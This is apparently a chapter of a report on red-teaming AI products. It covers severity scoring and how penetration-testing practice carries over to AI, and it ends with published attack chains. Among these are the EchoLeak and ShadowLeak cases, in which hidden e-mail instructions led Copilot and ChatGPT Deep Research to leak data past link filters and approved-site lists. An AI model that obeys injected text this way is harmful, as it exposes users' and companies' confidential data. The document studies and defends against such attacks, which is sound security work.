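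An attacker who gets past every layer may still not achieve their goal. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed participants phishing pages that had evaded a real detector. Some pages fooled most participants, but most people easily recognised others as fake. A test that counts only evasions would rate both groups of pages equally, although the second would earn a criminal very little.

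Some well-known demonstrations also fail this test. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS. In some, a realistic attacker would not have got what they wanted. In others, academics had attacked a system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. Such attacks deserve lower priority, but they are still worth keeping on record because motives can change when a product gains new functions, such as access to customer records.

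Microsoft's red team applies the same economic reasoning to defence. No product is completely secure, so the team aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. That requires estimating the attacker's gain as well as the company's loss, and the two can be very different. A ring might sell a customer list for a few thousand dollars, while the retailer spends hundreds of thousands on legal fees and notifying the people affected.

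### Turning impact into priorities

A red team that finds several problems has to advise the product's owner on which to fix first, and ranking them by attack success rate can give the wrong order. Suppose the retailer's assistant has 1,000 hostile conversations a year and insults the customer in 2% of them, at a cost of $50 each in apologies and refunds. The expected yearly cost is 0.02 × 1,000 × $50, or $1,000. If the fraud ring has a one in ten chance of completing its chain in a year, and the leak would cost the retailer $400,000, the expected yearly cost of the chain is $40,000.

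These figures are invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate the chance of a leak, but the order is fairly robust. If the chain were ten times less likely than the team thought, its expected cost would still be four times that of the insults. When researchers at Stanford compared human and automated testers, they also gave more weight to findings with greater impact.

A company with many AI products can use the same reasoning to choose what to test. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* advises organisations to list their AI systems and assess each one by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its potential impact. In OWASP's *AI security testing*, testers first agree on objectives that fit the organisation's requirements, then consider possible attackers and attack scenarios.

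People who cannot estimate losses, such as outside researchers reporting a flaw, can use a published severity scheme instead. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote an early one for Microsoft to supplement the company's scheme for traditional flaws. Microsoft (2023) later announced a fuller version to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common way to discuss impact.

In that scheme, a prompt injection's rating depends on what the attacker gains. Microsoft rates it "Critical" if it lets the attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to do something, such as click, the rating drops to "Important". An injection that only changes the model's output counts as a content issue, which the company assesses separately. The e-mail assistant's malicious link would be "Important" if it led to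 stolen data, because the user has to click on it.

This is close to the way a red team thinks, but the scheme still rates findings one at a time. In November 2024, Microsoft listed extracting the developer's hidden instructions from a model as "Not in scope". By June 2026, its red team was describing the disclosure of these instructions, tool names and rules for human approval as a key enabler of further attacks. Microsoft explains the difference by noting that leaked instructions mostly embarrass the developer of a simple chatbot, whereas an agent's instructions can show an attacker how to operate its tools. Both positions are defensible, but a researcher who followed the older scheme might not have reported the first step of a serious chain.

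OWASP has tried to put the difference that agents make into numbers. Its scoring system, AIVSS, starts with the CVSS score of a flaw and increases it according to ten traits of the agent, including its autonomy, its tools, its memory and its contact with other agents. In version 0.8, from March 2026, the assessor rates each trait at 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds the ratings up. The calculation is:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (total of traits ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

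AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 where protections are weak or absent and falls to 0.67 where they are strong and tested.

In one OWASP example, a disgruntled employee corrupts the documents that a public relations agent relies on, so that the agent leaks internal information. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8 ("Medium"), and the agent's traits total 7.5. The uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.1, which raises the score to 8.9, at the top of the "High" band.

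The formula captures something CVSS base scores leave out, but it may not separate findings well in a very capable agent. With traits totalling 7.5, a demonstrated attack and no effective protections, a flaw with a CVSS score of only 1.0 would score about 7.5, also "High". Every flaw would be "High" or "Critical" under those conditions. Assessors can avoid this by giving a low rating to any trait that doesn't matter for a particular flaw, but then the result depends heavily on their judgement.

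OWASP reasonably treats a large uplift for a small flaw as a sign that the agent's powers are the main problem, and advises the owner to restrict the agent's tools, memory or autonomy. A red team might well reach the same conclusion about the retailer's database permission. OWASP also warns against averaging scores or reading much into decimals, and describes the lower limit of the mitigation factor as provisional. The formula has no term for the value of the business function at stake, so two companies with the same agent and the same flaw could get the same score but face very different losses.

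OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, also includes impact assessment in its eight phases of a complete test: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described these phases in more detail when the draft was open for public comment.

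During planning, the team defines its objectives and agrees on the rules of engagement. It then gathers information about the product and maps the points where an attacker could influence it, along with the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts. After the attacks, the team checks whether a compromise can last beyond a single session and whether it can lead to actions the product should not allow. It then assesses what data the attacks exposed, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is. The last two phases cover the report and the repairs.

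Impact assessment comes sixth in this order, whereas Microsoft's team starts with it. A team that followed the phases strictly in order could spend weeks on attacks before asking whether they would harm anyone. The two approaches are compatible if planners name the harms when they set the objectives and testers use the sixth phase to check how much of each harm they achieved.

During remediation, testers turn successful attacks into automated tests that run whenever developers change the product. NeuralTrust also describes giving defenders a way to detect each confirmed attack. A scanner can then test for a chain that took people weeks to find, but the test may stop working if developers rename a tool or move a function, even if the weakness remains.

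### Harms without an attacker

Starting from an attacker seems to leave out much of what can go wrong with AI, because ordinary use can also cause harm. A chatbot can give dangerous advice to someone who asked an honest question, and an image generator can reproduce stereotypes for a user who wanted an illustration.

The actor in Microsoft's scheme need not be hostile. Its testers also imitate ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. In one case, they played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes with people such as a secretary and a boss, without stating anyone's gender, to see which genders the model would assign. According to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security practitioners, OWASP's 2025 guide likewise recommends considering the affected user's perspective as well as the adversary's.

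The scheme still works with these actors, but some of the reasoning about attack chains does not. An attacker looks for the weakest route and tries it repeatedly, so one reliable failure may be enough to cause serious harm. Ordinary users don't search for failures, so the number harmed depends on how often a failure occurs in normal use. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one in 10,000 conversations and has a million conversations a day, about 100 people a day receive it. A few testers could talk to the chatbot for a week and never see the problem.

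To estimate such a rate, developers need a large sample of realistic conversations and a consistent way to judge the answers. Red teamers can help decide what to measure by finding a kind of failure that nobody had considered. Microsoft's team distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking, which measures models on a fixed set of tests. Its image-generator case could show how often the model depicts bosses as men only if the testers had generated enough images from a representative set of requests.

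Some weaknesses can harm people even without an attacker. A customer of the retailer might mistype an order number and receive a stranger's address, because the assistant's database account can read every record. Narrowing the account's permissions would prevent both this accident and the fraud ring's attack, which is another reason to make that repair first.

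## How far penetration-testing practice carries over to AI products

Penetration testers routinely agree rules with the system's owner, scan for vulnerabilities, exploit what they find, record how to reproduce it, and test again after the repair. These practices all work on the software around an AI model, but several need changing for the model itself. Published research suggests that people who test models and people who test networks have so far learned little from each other.

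### Two literatures that barely overlap

In *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming, which attacks ordinary software and networks. They recorded which stages of a red team's work the papers mentioned. Every AI paper described exploiting an AI component, but none reported scanning, vulnerability analysis, exploitation of ordinary software, or the planning that comes before a test. The cyber papers covered more of the stages, but none reported exploiting an AI component.

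Part of this contrast may come from how the researchers sorted the papers. If a cyber red team had written about attacking a language model, the researchers might well have classified its paper as an AI paper. The lack of ordinary security work in the AI papers is stronger evidence of a real difference, because a paper on AI red teaming could have included such work.

The counts come from a systematic review that members of the same group published as a technical report, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* doesn't explain how the review selected its papers. In an earlier survey, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, an overlapping team (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reported searching five research archives and databases for "red-teaming", "jailbreak" and two similar terms. They also added papers they already knew and followed up references, which gave them 104 papers. A search like that is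 good at finding research on tricking models, but it could easily miss an account of testers who reached a customer database through a chatbot and called their work a penetration test. If the later review used similar terms, its selection of AI papers would lean towards attacks on models.

Papers are also an imperfect record of what testers do. Researchers get published for new attacks but rarely for finding out-of-date servers, and companies keep most of their testing private, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. Some AI red teams do examine ordinary software. Microsoft's, for example, found an outdated video component in one AI product. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the two research communities work separately, but much weaker evidence of how company teams spend their time.

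### The "security theater" criticism

Feffer and colleagues argue that red teaming, as public documents define it, comes close to security theater when it is offered as a cure for every AI risk. Security theater makes people feel safer without protecting them much. They don't dismiss the practice, and they accept that companies may use it effectively in private.

Besides the 104 papers, the review examined public accounts of six exercises, all from 2023 or earlier. The exercises tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models at DEF CON 2023. Some had a specific aim, such as assessing risks to national security, while others looked for anything "harmful". Crowdsourced testers had roughly 30 to 50 minutes for each task and tended to concentrate on whatever was easiest to trigger. Only half of the accounts gave specific examples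 of the harmful behaviour, and readers often couldn't tell whether the developer had dealt with it. None of the six exercises led the developer to withhold the model.

That last finding is weaker than it looks. Feffer and colleagues found their cases through public reports and news stories, and a company that shelved a model after testing might never publish a report about it. Releasing a model after repairing it can also be a reasonable decision. In every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The more serious complaint is that there is no standard for what to disclose, so an outsider can't tell a thorough exercise from a token one.

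Of the 104 papers in their survey, 69 studied what Feffer and colleagues call "dissentive" risks, where people disagree about what counts as harmful, as with hate speech. Only 19 studied "consentive" risks, such as leaks of private information, which nearly everyone agrees are harmful. Another 14 covered both and two covered neither. The leak of customer records in the retailer example belongs to the less studied group, although penetration testers usually look for this kind of harm.

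Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" if nobody acts on the results. They want organisations to track, rank and fix each problem, then check that the fix has caused no new trouble. They base their argument on the history of red teaming and other people's research, not on new tests. The same warning applies to any penetration test whose report goes unread.

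One reply is that the critics expect too much of a test. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), written after a workshop with people from universities, government and industry, points out that red teaming measures security and doesn't improve it. Testers can prove that a weakness exists but not that none remains. On this view, the fault lies with the company that says "we red-teamed it" and lets customers conclude that the product is safe. Sinha and colleagues reply more practically that AI red teams could fix much of the vagueness by borrowing the habits of cyber red teams.

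### Reproducing a finding and confirming a repair

A penetration tester can usually write down steps that reproduce a flaw in ordinary software. Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, warns that the same prompt injection may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Van Tuyl, who runs testing services at the security company SpecterOps, advises testers to log every input and output, repeat each attack, and record the conditions under which it worked. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* also recommends reporting the risk as a probability, which it contrasts with the "found it, fix it" mentality of traditional penetration testing.

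Variable replies also make it harder to confirm a repair. Suppose an attack worked in 5% of attempts before the repair, and afterwards the tester tries it 20 times without success. Even if the repair did nothing, 20 independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. The tester needs 59 straight failures to bring that figure below 5%. Even then, a reworded version of the attack may still get through.

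When a supplier hosts the model, it may change between tests. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, note that users of hosted models often can't see which version they have, and can't reproduce a problem once the supplier has fixed it. The retailer's testers might therefore credit the retailer's repair with an improvement that came from the supplier, and that the next update could undo. Cattell and colleagues propose keeping the evidence from every accepted report and rerunning it periodically, since a problem that disappears in one version can return in another.

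### Flaws that cannot be patched

Many well-known weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues cite images altered so that a classifier mislabels them, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress towards a robust defence. A programmer can often repair ordinary software by changing a few lines of code, but Cattell and colleagues write that fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining what it is for. If the developer has published the model's parameters, people will keep using the copies they have already downloaded.

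Network security teams have managed such flaws for years. Sinha and colleagues mention Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, which carries routing information between the networks that make up the internet. The protocol is inherently insecure, but too many networks depend on it for it to be replaced. Defenders block known exploits, make attacks harder, and add other layers of protection.

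Sinha and colleagues want testers to record an unpatchable AI flaw as a class of weakness, and each way of exploiting it as a separate finding. Software security already makes a similar distinction, with one catalogue for general types of weakness and another for individual flaws in particular products.

The retailer's report would then list the model's tendency to follow injected text as a permanent condition, and the database account's excessive permission as a finding to repair. This works well for attack chains, because a defender who can't patch one step can remove another. It works much less well for a model with no other components, since there may be nothing else in the chain to repair.

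### Deciding what counts as a flaw

Testers have to agree that something is a flaw before they can rate its severity. CVE, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability the same way for every product, as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Cattell and colleagues think this definition leaves out too much of what goes wrong with AI, including bias. They instead define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, which the developer sets out in a document called a model card.

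The same behaviour can be a flaw in one product and not in another. One developer might release a bare language model with a warning that it can produce hate speech, and another might build a product from that model and promise that its filter blocks hate speech. If hate speech appears, it is a flaw only in the second developer's product.

A drawback is that developers can reduce their flaws by promising less. Cattell and colleagues try to prevent this with a "common use" clause, which brings a purpose into scope once enough people use a model for it, even if the developer never mentioned it. They don't specify how many people are enough.

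Penetration testers can avoid much of this difficulty when the harm is conventional. If the retailer's assistant gives one customer another customer's address, testers can tell that this is serious without consulting a model card. Ratings based on what an attacker gains therefore carry over fairly well to chains that end in stolen data or money, but badly to offensive or misleading answers, where the seriousness depends on who is asking and why.

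### Rules of engagement when a supplier owns the model

The rules of engagement limit what testers may touch and protect both sides of a test. Sinha and colleagues say the rules should give reasonable legal protection to testers who act in good faith and settle what testers may publish and when. For AI products, Sinha and colleagues would add precautions for the testers, who may spend days reading disturbing output.

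The retailer can authorise an attack on its own website and database, but it can't give permission on behalf of the company that supplies the model. This is common, since Van Tuyl reports that most organisations build applications around a model from an outside provider.

Suppliers' terms can forbid the behaviour a tester needs to try. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of leading AI companies prohibited independent research into most sensitive model flaws. Some researchers working in good faith had lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Others reportedly chose milder topics to avoid trouble, which is another reason not to treat published papers as a full record. Much of this evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, so it shows that the problem existed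 in early 2024 but not how common it was.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith researchers who followed the company's disclosure policy from legal action. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities or non-profits vet researchers, or by giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. These proposals were for research in the public interest. A commercial tester would do better to get the supplier's written permission before starting, particularly if the test uses the same account as the live assistant, because a suspension could take the assistant offline.

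Even with permission, testers may not know which component they have tested. When a hosted product refuses a request, the model may have declined, a separate filter may have caught the input, or the interface may have cut off the answer. Who has to make the repair depends on which of these happened. If the supplier refuses permission altogether, the testers can assume that an attacker already controls the model's output and examine what the rest of the product would let that attacker do. Their report should then state that they skipped a step, as with the "leg-up" in European financial tests.

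### Telling everyone who needs to know

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the software security routine for reporting flaws, the finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. This works well when one company makes the faulty product, but many AI models have similar weaknesses, so several companies may need to know about a flaw found in one of them.

A team that included Google researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, and OpenAI fixed the problem. According to Sinha and colleagues, Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues suggest that better coordination might have prevented this, although disclosure clearly isn't enough if a company doesn't act on published findings.

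In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The reporting forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Most systems recorded the model's name but not its version or how the reporter had accessed it, details that developers said they needed to fix a flaw. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

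The proposed remedy is a single form with six required fields, which the reporter can send to many developers, public agencies and databases at once. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and the designers removed several sources of confusion as a result. The designers have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

Attack chains create another difficulty because each company may learn about only one step. The retailer's model supplier might reasonably give low priority to a report that its model follows injected text, since the retailer controls the permission that made the attack serious. A useful report would have to describe the whole chain to every recipient, but the retailer may not want to reveal that much about its database.

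### The DEF CON 2024 exercise

In August 2024 the DEF CON hacker conference held an exercise modelled on software bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes it from the organisers' side. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. They tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a separate filter called WildGuard.

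The organisers wrote a model card with deliberately unachievable claims and invited participants to prove it wrong. A panel from the developer and its partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged whether each report was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether the behaviour contradicted the card. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) explains that the previous year's contest had rewarded single prompts that produced a bad answer. This time participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce one.

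Suppose a model card claims that the filter misses no more than 1% of harmful requests. If the true rate is exactly 1%, a tester who makes 100 independent requests will see at least one miss about 63% of the time, so a single miss proves very little. Five or more misses would happen only about once in 300 such tests, which is good evidence against the claim. The calculation fails if the tester makes thousands of requests and reports only some of them. The organisers guarded against this by recording every prompt and reply.

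Participants were not used to gathering this kind of evidence at first. The panel returned most reports at the first stage of review, usually because they showed a single example of a known kind of failure. During the first day, the panel began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants then produced so many jailbreaks that the panel had stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the day. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel rejected single prompts, benefited from the $50 payments, and was frustrated again when jailbreaks stopped qualifying. After several discussions with the panel, the engineer learned to demonstrate systematic failures and left with $2,350.

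A penetration tester would not normally accept a change to the manual as the repair for a break-in, but repairs in AI can work that way. The model card appeared to support every common use, so a policy researcher asked the model for legal advice and got it, some of it wrong. The panel responded by changing the card to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes harm less likely among responsible users, which may be true, but the model could still give the same advice to anyone who asked.

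The other result was closer to ordinary security work. While processing reports, the panel discovered that the filter had a more permissive setting than expected. When WildGuard flagged a request, the software prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse instead of blocking the answer, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants had been finding the effects by prompting, but they couldn't see the cause, which was how the two components were connected. Testers with access to the configuration might have found it much sooner.

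The exercise improved how people report flaws, but it took a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review, and the panel needed legal and other specialists, as well as volunteers to help participants in person. The exercise also tested only a model and its filter, with no customer database to steal from, so it couldn't show whether the same discipline would work for an attack chain that runs through several companies' software.

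### A branch of cybersecurity or a separate field

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. Like Microsoft's team, they reason that attackers use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, so a team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, is not imitating an attacker. Testing the components separately can also mislead, because safe components can be dangerous in combination, and a product can be secure despite an insecure model if the right controls surround the model.

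Another argument for extending cyber red teaming to AI is that it should be quicker and cheaper than building a second set of institutions. Cyber red teams adapted to the internet, cloud computing and networked household devices without starting again each time. They already have rules of engagement, threat models, disclosure procedures and well-maintained tools, whereas much of the software for AI red teaming is research code.

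Van Tuyl's experience supports this view. Most of the problems Van Tuyl describes in AI products are old ones, such as accounts with too much access and credentials that work on too many systems. The main new one is prompt injection, which Van Tuyl compares to deceiving a person. But Van Tuyl gives no counts, SpecterOps sells this kind of testing, and its clients presumably have the kind of product it is good at testing.

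The opposing view is that AI differs in kind and needs its own rules. Sinha and colleagues cite Longpre and others as proposing separate centres for disclosing AI flaws, and Bucknall and Trager as proposing separate bug bounties with different expectations of testers. Some who hold this view also fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a quickly changing field.

Cattell and colleagues make the most detailed case for separate rules. People expect a model to make some mistakes, so one bad answer doesn't show a flaw the way one successful break-in does. A spam filter that misses an e-mail is working normally, but a reliable method of getting past it deserves a report. Telling flaws from normal errors takes statistics, and often data that only the developer has. A developer could reject a valid report by claiming the errors are normal, and a critic could cherry-pick examples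 to make a sound system look biased. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose an independent panel that could examine the developer's confidential data and settle the dispute.

Some harms also involve no attack. McGregor and colleagues point to two incidents in which lawyers submitted court documents citing cases that a language model had invented. The false citations harmed clients and courts. A penetration tester has no method for deciding how often a model may invent a case before its developer has to act.

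Sinha and colleagues reply that the systems' vulnerabilities don't differ in kind even if the systems do, because attackers move freely between them. This reply addresses the argument about attackers but not the one about lawyers. Elsewhere they concede that AI brings social and psychological risks beyond the usual concerns of cybersecurity, and they advise red teams to consult psychologists, chemists or other specialists when those risks are in scope. CSET takes a middle position, describing prompt-based testing and cyber red teaming as distinct tests that need different skills and can't replace each other. A single team could still do both.

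The case for treating AI red teaming as a branch of cybersecurity is stronger for attack chains that cross from the model into other software, while the case for separate rules is stronger where harm comes from ordinary use or where people have to decide how many errors are too many. Neither side has tested its proposal by giving the same product to a mixed team and to two separate teams, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

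In practice the two camps have moved closer together. Longpre's group built its 2026 reporting form with MITRE and CERT, a long-established coordinator of software vulnerability reports, and designed it to connect existing channels instead of replacing them. The form asks early on whether harm has already happened and whether someone malicious could exploit the flaw. It could be used to report both the invented court cases and the retailer's data leak, with different questions for each.

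## Published cases of chained attacks on AI products

Security researchers have published several complete attack chains against AI products already in use at work. Their reports describe the weaknesses each chain combined and what an attacker would have gained. But researchers choose which attacks to write up, so the reports are poor evidence of how common such chains are.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

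Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the e-mails and files the employee can open. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found that a stranger could steal some of that material by sending the employee a single e-mail. The attack became known as EchoLeak, and the CVE catalogue lists it as CVE-2025-32711. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the chain from public documents, without reproducing the attack.

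The attacker needs no account at the company and no access to Copilot. The e-mail contains only text that looks like ordinary business, with no malicious attachment. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the e-mail along with internal documents. The model follows the instructions in the e-mail and puts confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's device automatically requests that address, which sends the details to the attacker. The attack is "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open a link, although they do have to use Copilot.

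The attack got past all of Microsoft's defences along this route. The last column of the table is inference, because neither Aim Labs nor Reddy and Gujral report running a scanner on the separate parts.

| Part of the product | What went wrong | What a test of that part alone might have reported |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for prompt injection in incoming text | It missed instructions that looked like ordinary business | A share of test injections gets through |
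| Filter for outside links in answers | It didn't recognise every kind of link | The filter is incomplete |
| Chat window | It loaded images without asking the user | Probably nothing, since most web pages do this |
| Browser's list of approved sites | One approved Microsoft service could pass requests on to other sites | The list is broader than necessary |

With only the first two weaknesses, the attacker would have needed the employee to click a link. Automatic image loading removed the need for a click, but the browser still blocked the request because the attacker's site was not on the approved list. The attacker got around that block by using the approved Microsoft service. A scanner could have reported several of these weaknesses without indicating that a stranger could read company files.

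A customer's own vulnerability scanner would have been even less useful. Microsoft's entry for the flaw, as reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE, tags it as affecting only a hosted service, so customers had no installed version to check. Microsoft also completed its repair in May 2025, before the entry appeared on 11 June, so the flaw was gone before a scanner could have had it in its database. A prompt-sending scanner might have caught the chain, but only if it had tested the complete product, planted a secret in a file, watched for outgoing requests and included a suitable e-mail in its stored tests.

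Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3 ("Critical"), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5 ("High"), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both agreed that a stranger could carry out the attack over the network without any action by the user. In the assessment reproduced in Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the NVD counted only a serious loss of confidentiality and assumed that the damage would stay within the flawed component.

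Under the CVSS version 3.1 formula, changing only that last assumption raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6. To reach 9.3, an assessor must also count a small loss of integrity (the attacker can alter something) or availability (the attacker can disrupt the service). More than half of the gap therefore comes from whether the damage crossed from one component to another, which is difficult to judge when an assistant's purpose is to connect e-mail, files and a chat window.

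Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, and customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now removes certain links and images from outside material, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to limit Copilot's use of outside messages. Both changes restrict what reaches the model, so they can help even if the model still follows a stranger's instructions.

Reddy and Gujral are less clear about which defence would have been enough. They argue in the text that strictly separating outside messages from internal documents could have blocked EchoLeak, but their table of defences lists that measure as failing against the final leak and strict limits on outgoing requests as succeeding. They ran no experiments that could settle the question.

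A similar chain had already worked against Copilot. In *Trust No AI* (2024), the security researcher Rehberger describes an attack, discovered in February 2024, in which an e-mail made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link. The attacker received the data only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, but six months later Aim Labs had a chain that also began with an e-mail and needed no click. In an attack tree, the two would be alternative branches leading to the same goal, so fixing the first flaw left the second branch open. Under Microsoft's severity scheme for AI flaws, removing the click would raise such an attack from "Important" to "Critical".

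### ShadowLeak in ChatGPT

ShadowLeak, which researchers at the security company Radware found in 2025, also began with an e-mail. It affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that searches for information over many steps, when a user had connected it to Gmail and the web. Text in the e-mail that a human reader couldn't see instructed the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox and send it to the attacker by visiting a web address that contained it.

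The agent made that visit from the service's own servers. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, records from the user's browser and the company's computers might therefore contain no trace of the theft. In the retailer example, a monitoring system raised an alert that an employee dismissed, but a company whose employee fell victim to ShadowLeak might have received no alert.

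OpenAI received the report in June 2025, fixed the problem in early August and acknowledged in September that it was resolved. The researchers demonstrated an attack but did not uncover a campaign against real users.

The product worked as intended, apart from the model's tendency to follow the hidden text. The user wanted an agent that could read e-mail and visit websites. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) cites programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of exposure to untrusted material, access to sensitive data, and a way to communicate with the outside. EchoLeak relied on the same three conditions.

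A scanner that tested the Gmail connection and the web browser separately would probably have reported that both worked correctly, though this too is inference. A company could do better with a simple inventory of its AI agents that flags any with all three properties. It would flag many agents, because the same three properties make them useful. The inventory could show where an attack chain is possible, but testers would still have to find out whether the product's defences stop it.

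### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, that Cathedral's AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. The way in was business software from other suppliers, not an AI model. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) relays both companies' accounts from *The Washington Post*, which had reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report.

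Cathedral said its agents took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems. The exposed data included business contacts at customers and partners, and some basic user account records. According to Anthropic, the researchers did not reach users' conversations with Claude, source code or model parameters.

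The companies also described the effort differently. Cathedral gave a figure of 12 hours, while Anthropic said the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both statements can be true, because the 12 hours may cover only the successful route. A defender estimating the effort such an attack takes would need to include the failed attempts, since a real attacker also has to spend time on those. European financial red team tests avoid this problem by requiring testers to report the routes that failed.

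The disagreement about impact is harder to resolve. Cathedral's draft called the findings a "wake-up call for every company in America". 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a fuller account of the *Post*'s report, adds that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. Some of the Slack messages discussed advanced AI models, and an attacker might have used the messages to plan a further step towards the models. But Cathedral is not reported to have shown that this step was possible. FIRST's rule against scoring uncertain damage would exclude it, though a red team would want to know whether it existed.

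Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Anthropic said that Cathedral had not fully followed the programme's rules or disclosed everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum, following good practice in security research. Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without a complete record of what the agents did.

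Any tester who finds a way in faces a similar problem. A tester who stops at the first successful login has shown little about the possible harm, but reading salaries and private messages to show more causes some of that harm. In a commissioned red team exercise, the parties can agree in advance which files are targets and when to stop. Bug bounty rules are usually the same for everyone and written before anybody knows what a particular participant will find.

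Both companies also had reasons to present the incident in their own favour. Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government and businesses, so a dramatic break-in is good advertising, while Anthropic would prefer a minor one. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the *Post*'s request. He thought Cathedral had found a serious problem, that outside applications connected to company systems are a common difficulty, and that Anthropic could have managed them better.

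凤凰网 also reports that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral disclosed it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. Anthropic then disabled the affected software until its suppliers confirmed a fix. Neither company has named the software, so it is unclear whether an ordinary scanner could have detected the flaws. Checking what each outside application was allowed to read might have revealed excessive access, but that is an inference. The same route could have worked against a bank, so the case is evidence about the security of AI companies more than of AI products.

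### A kill chain for prompt injection

Brodt, Schneier and colleagues argue that prompt injection has developed into a way of delivering malicious software. They call such attacks "promptware" and divide them into seven stages, adapting the kill chain that Hutchins and colleagues devised for network intrusions. They apply the stages to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026.

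The last column below counts the entries in their list of incidents.

| Stage | What happens | Incidents that include it, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text reaches the model | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its training or instructions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model look for useful data and tools | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives to affect later use | 17 |
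| Command and control | The attacker sends the compromised product new instructions | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker causes the intended harm | 36 |

Of the 36 incidents, 22 included at least four stages, and nine of those included five, the most in any incident. One of the nine was an attack on Google Assistant that began with a calendar invitation and could stream video of the user or control devices in the home.

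Reconnaissance seems rare partly because of how Brodt and colleagues define it. They count it only when the injected text explores the product during the attack, and most attackers had already chosen their steps for a particular product. But Microsoft's red team found that details extracted from an agent beforehand were important to many of its most harmful chains. The single incident in the table therefore doesn't show that such details are safe to reveal.

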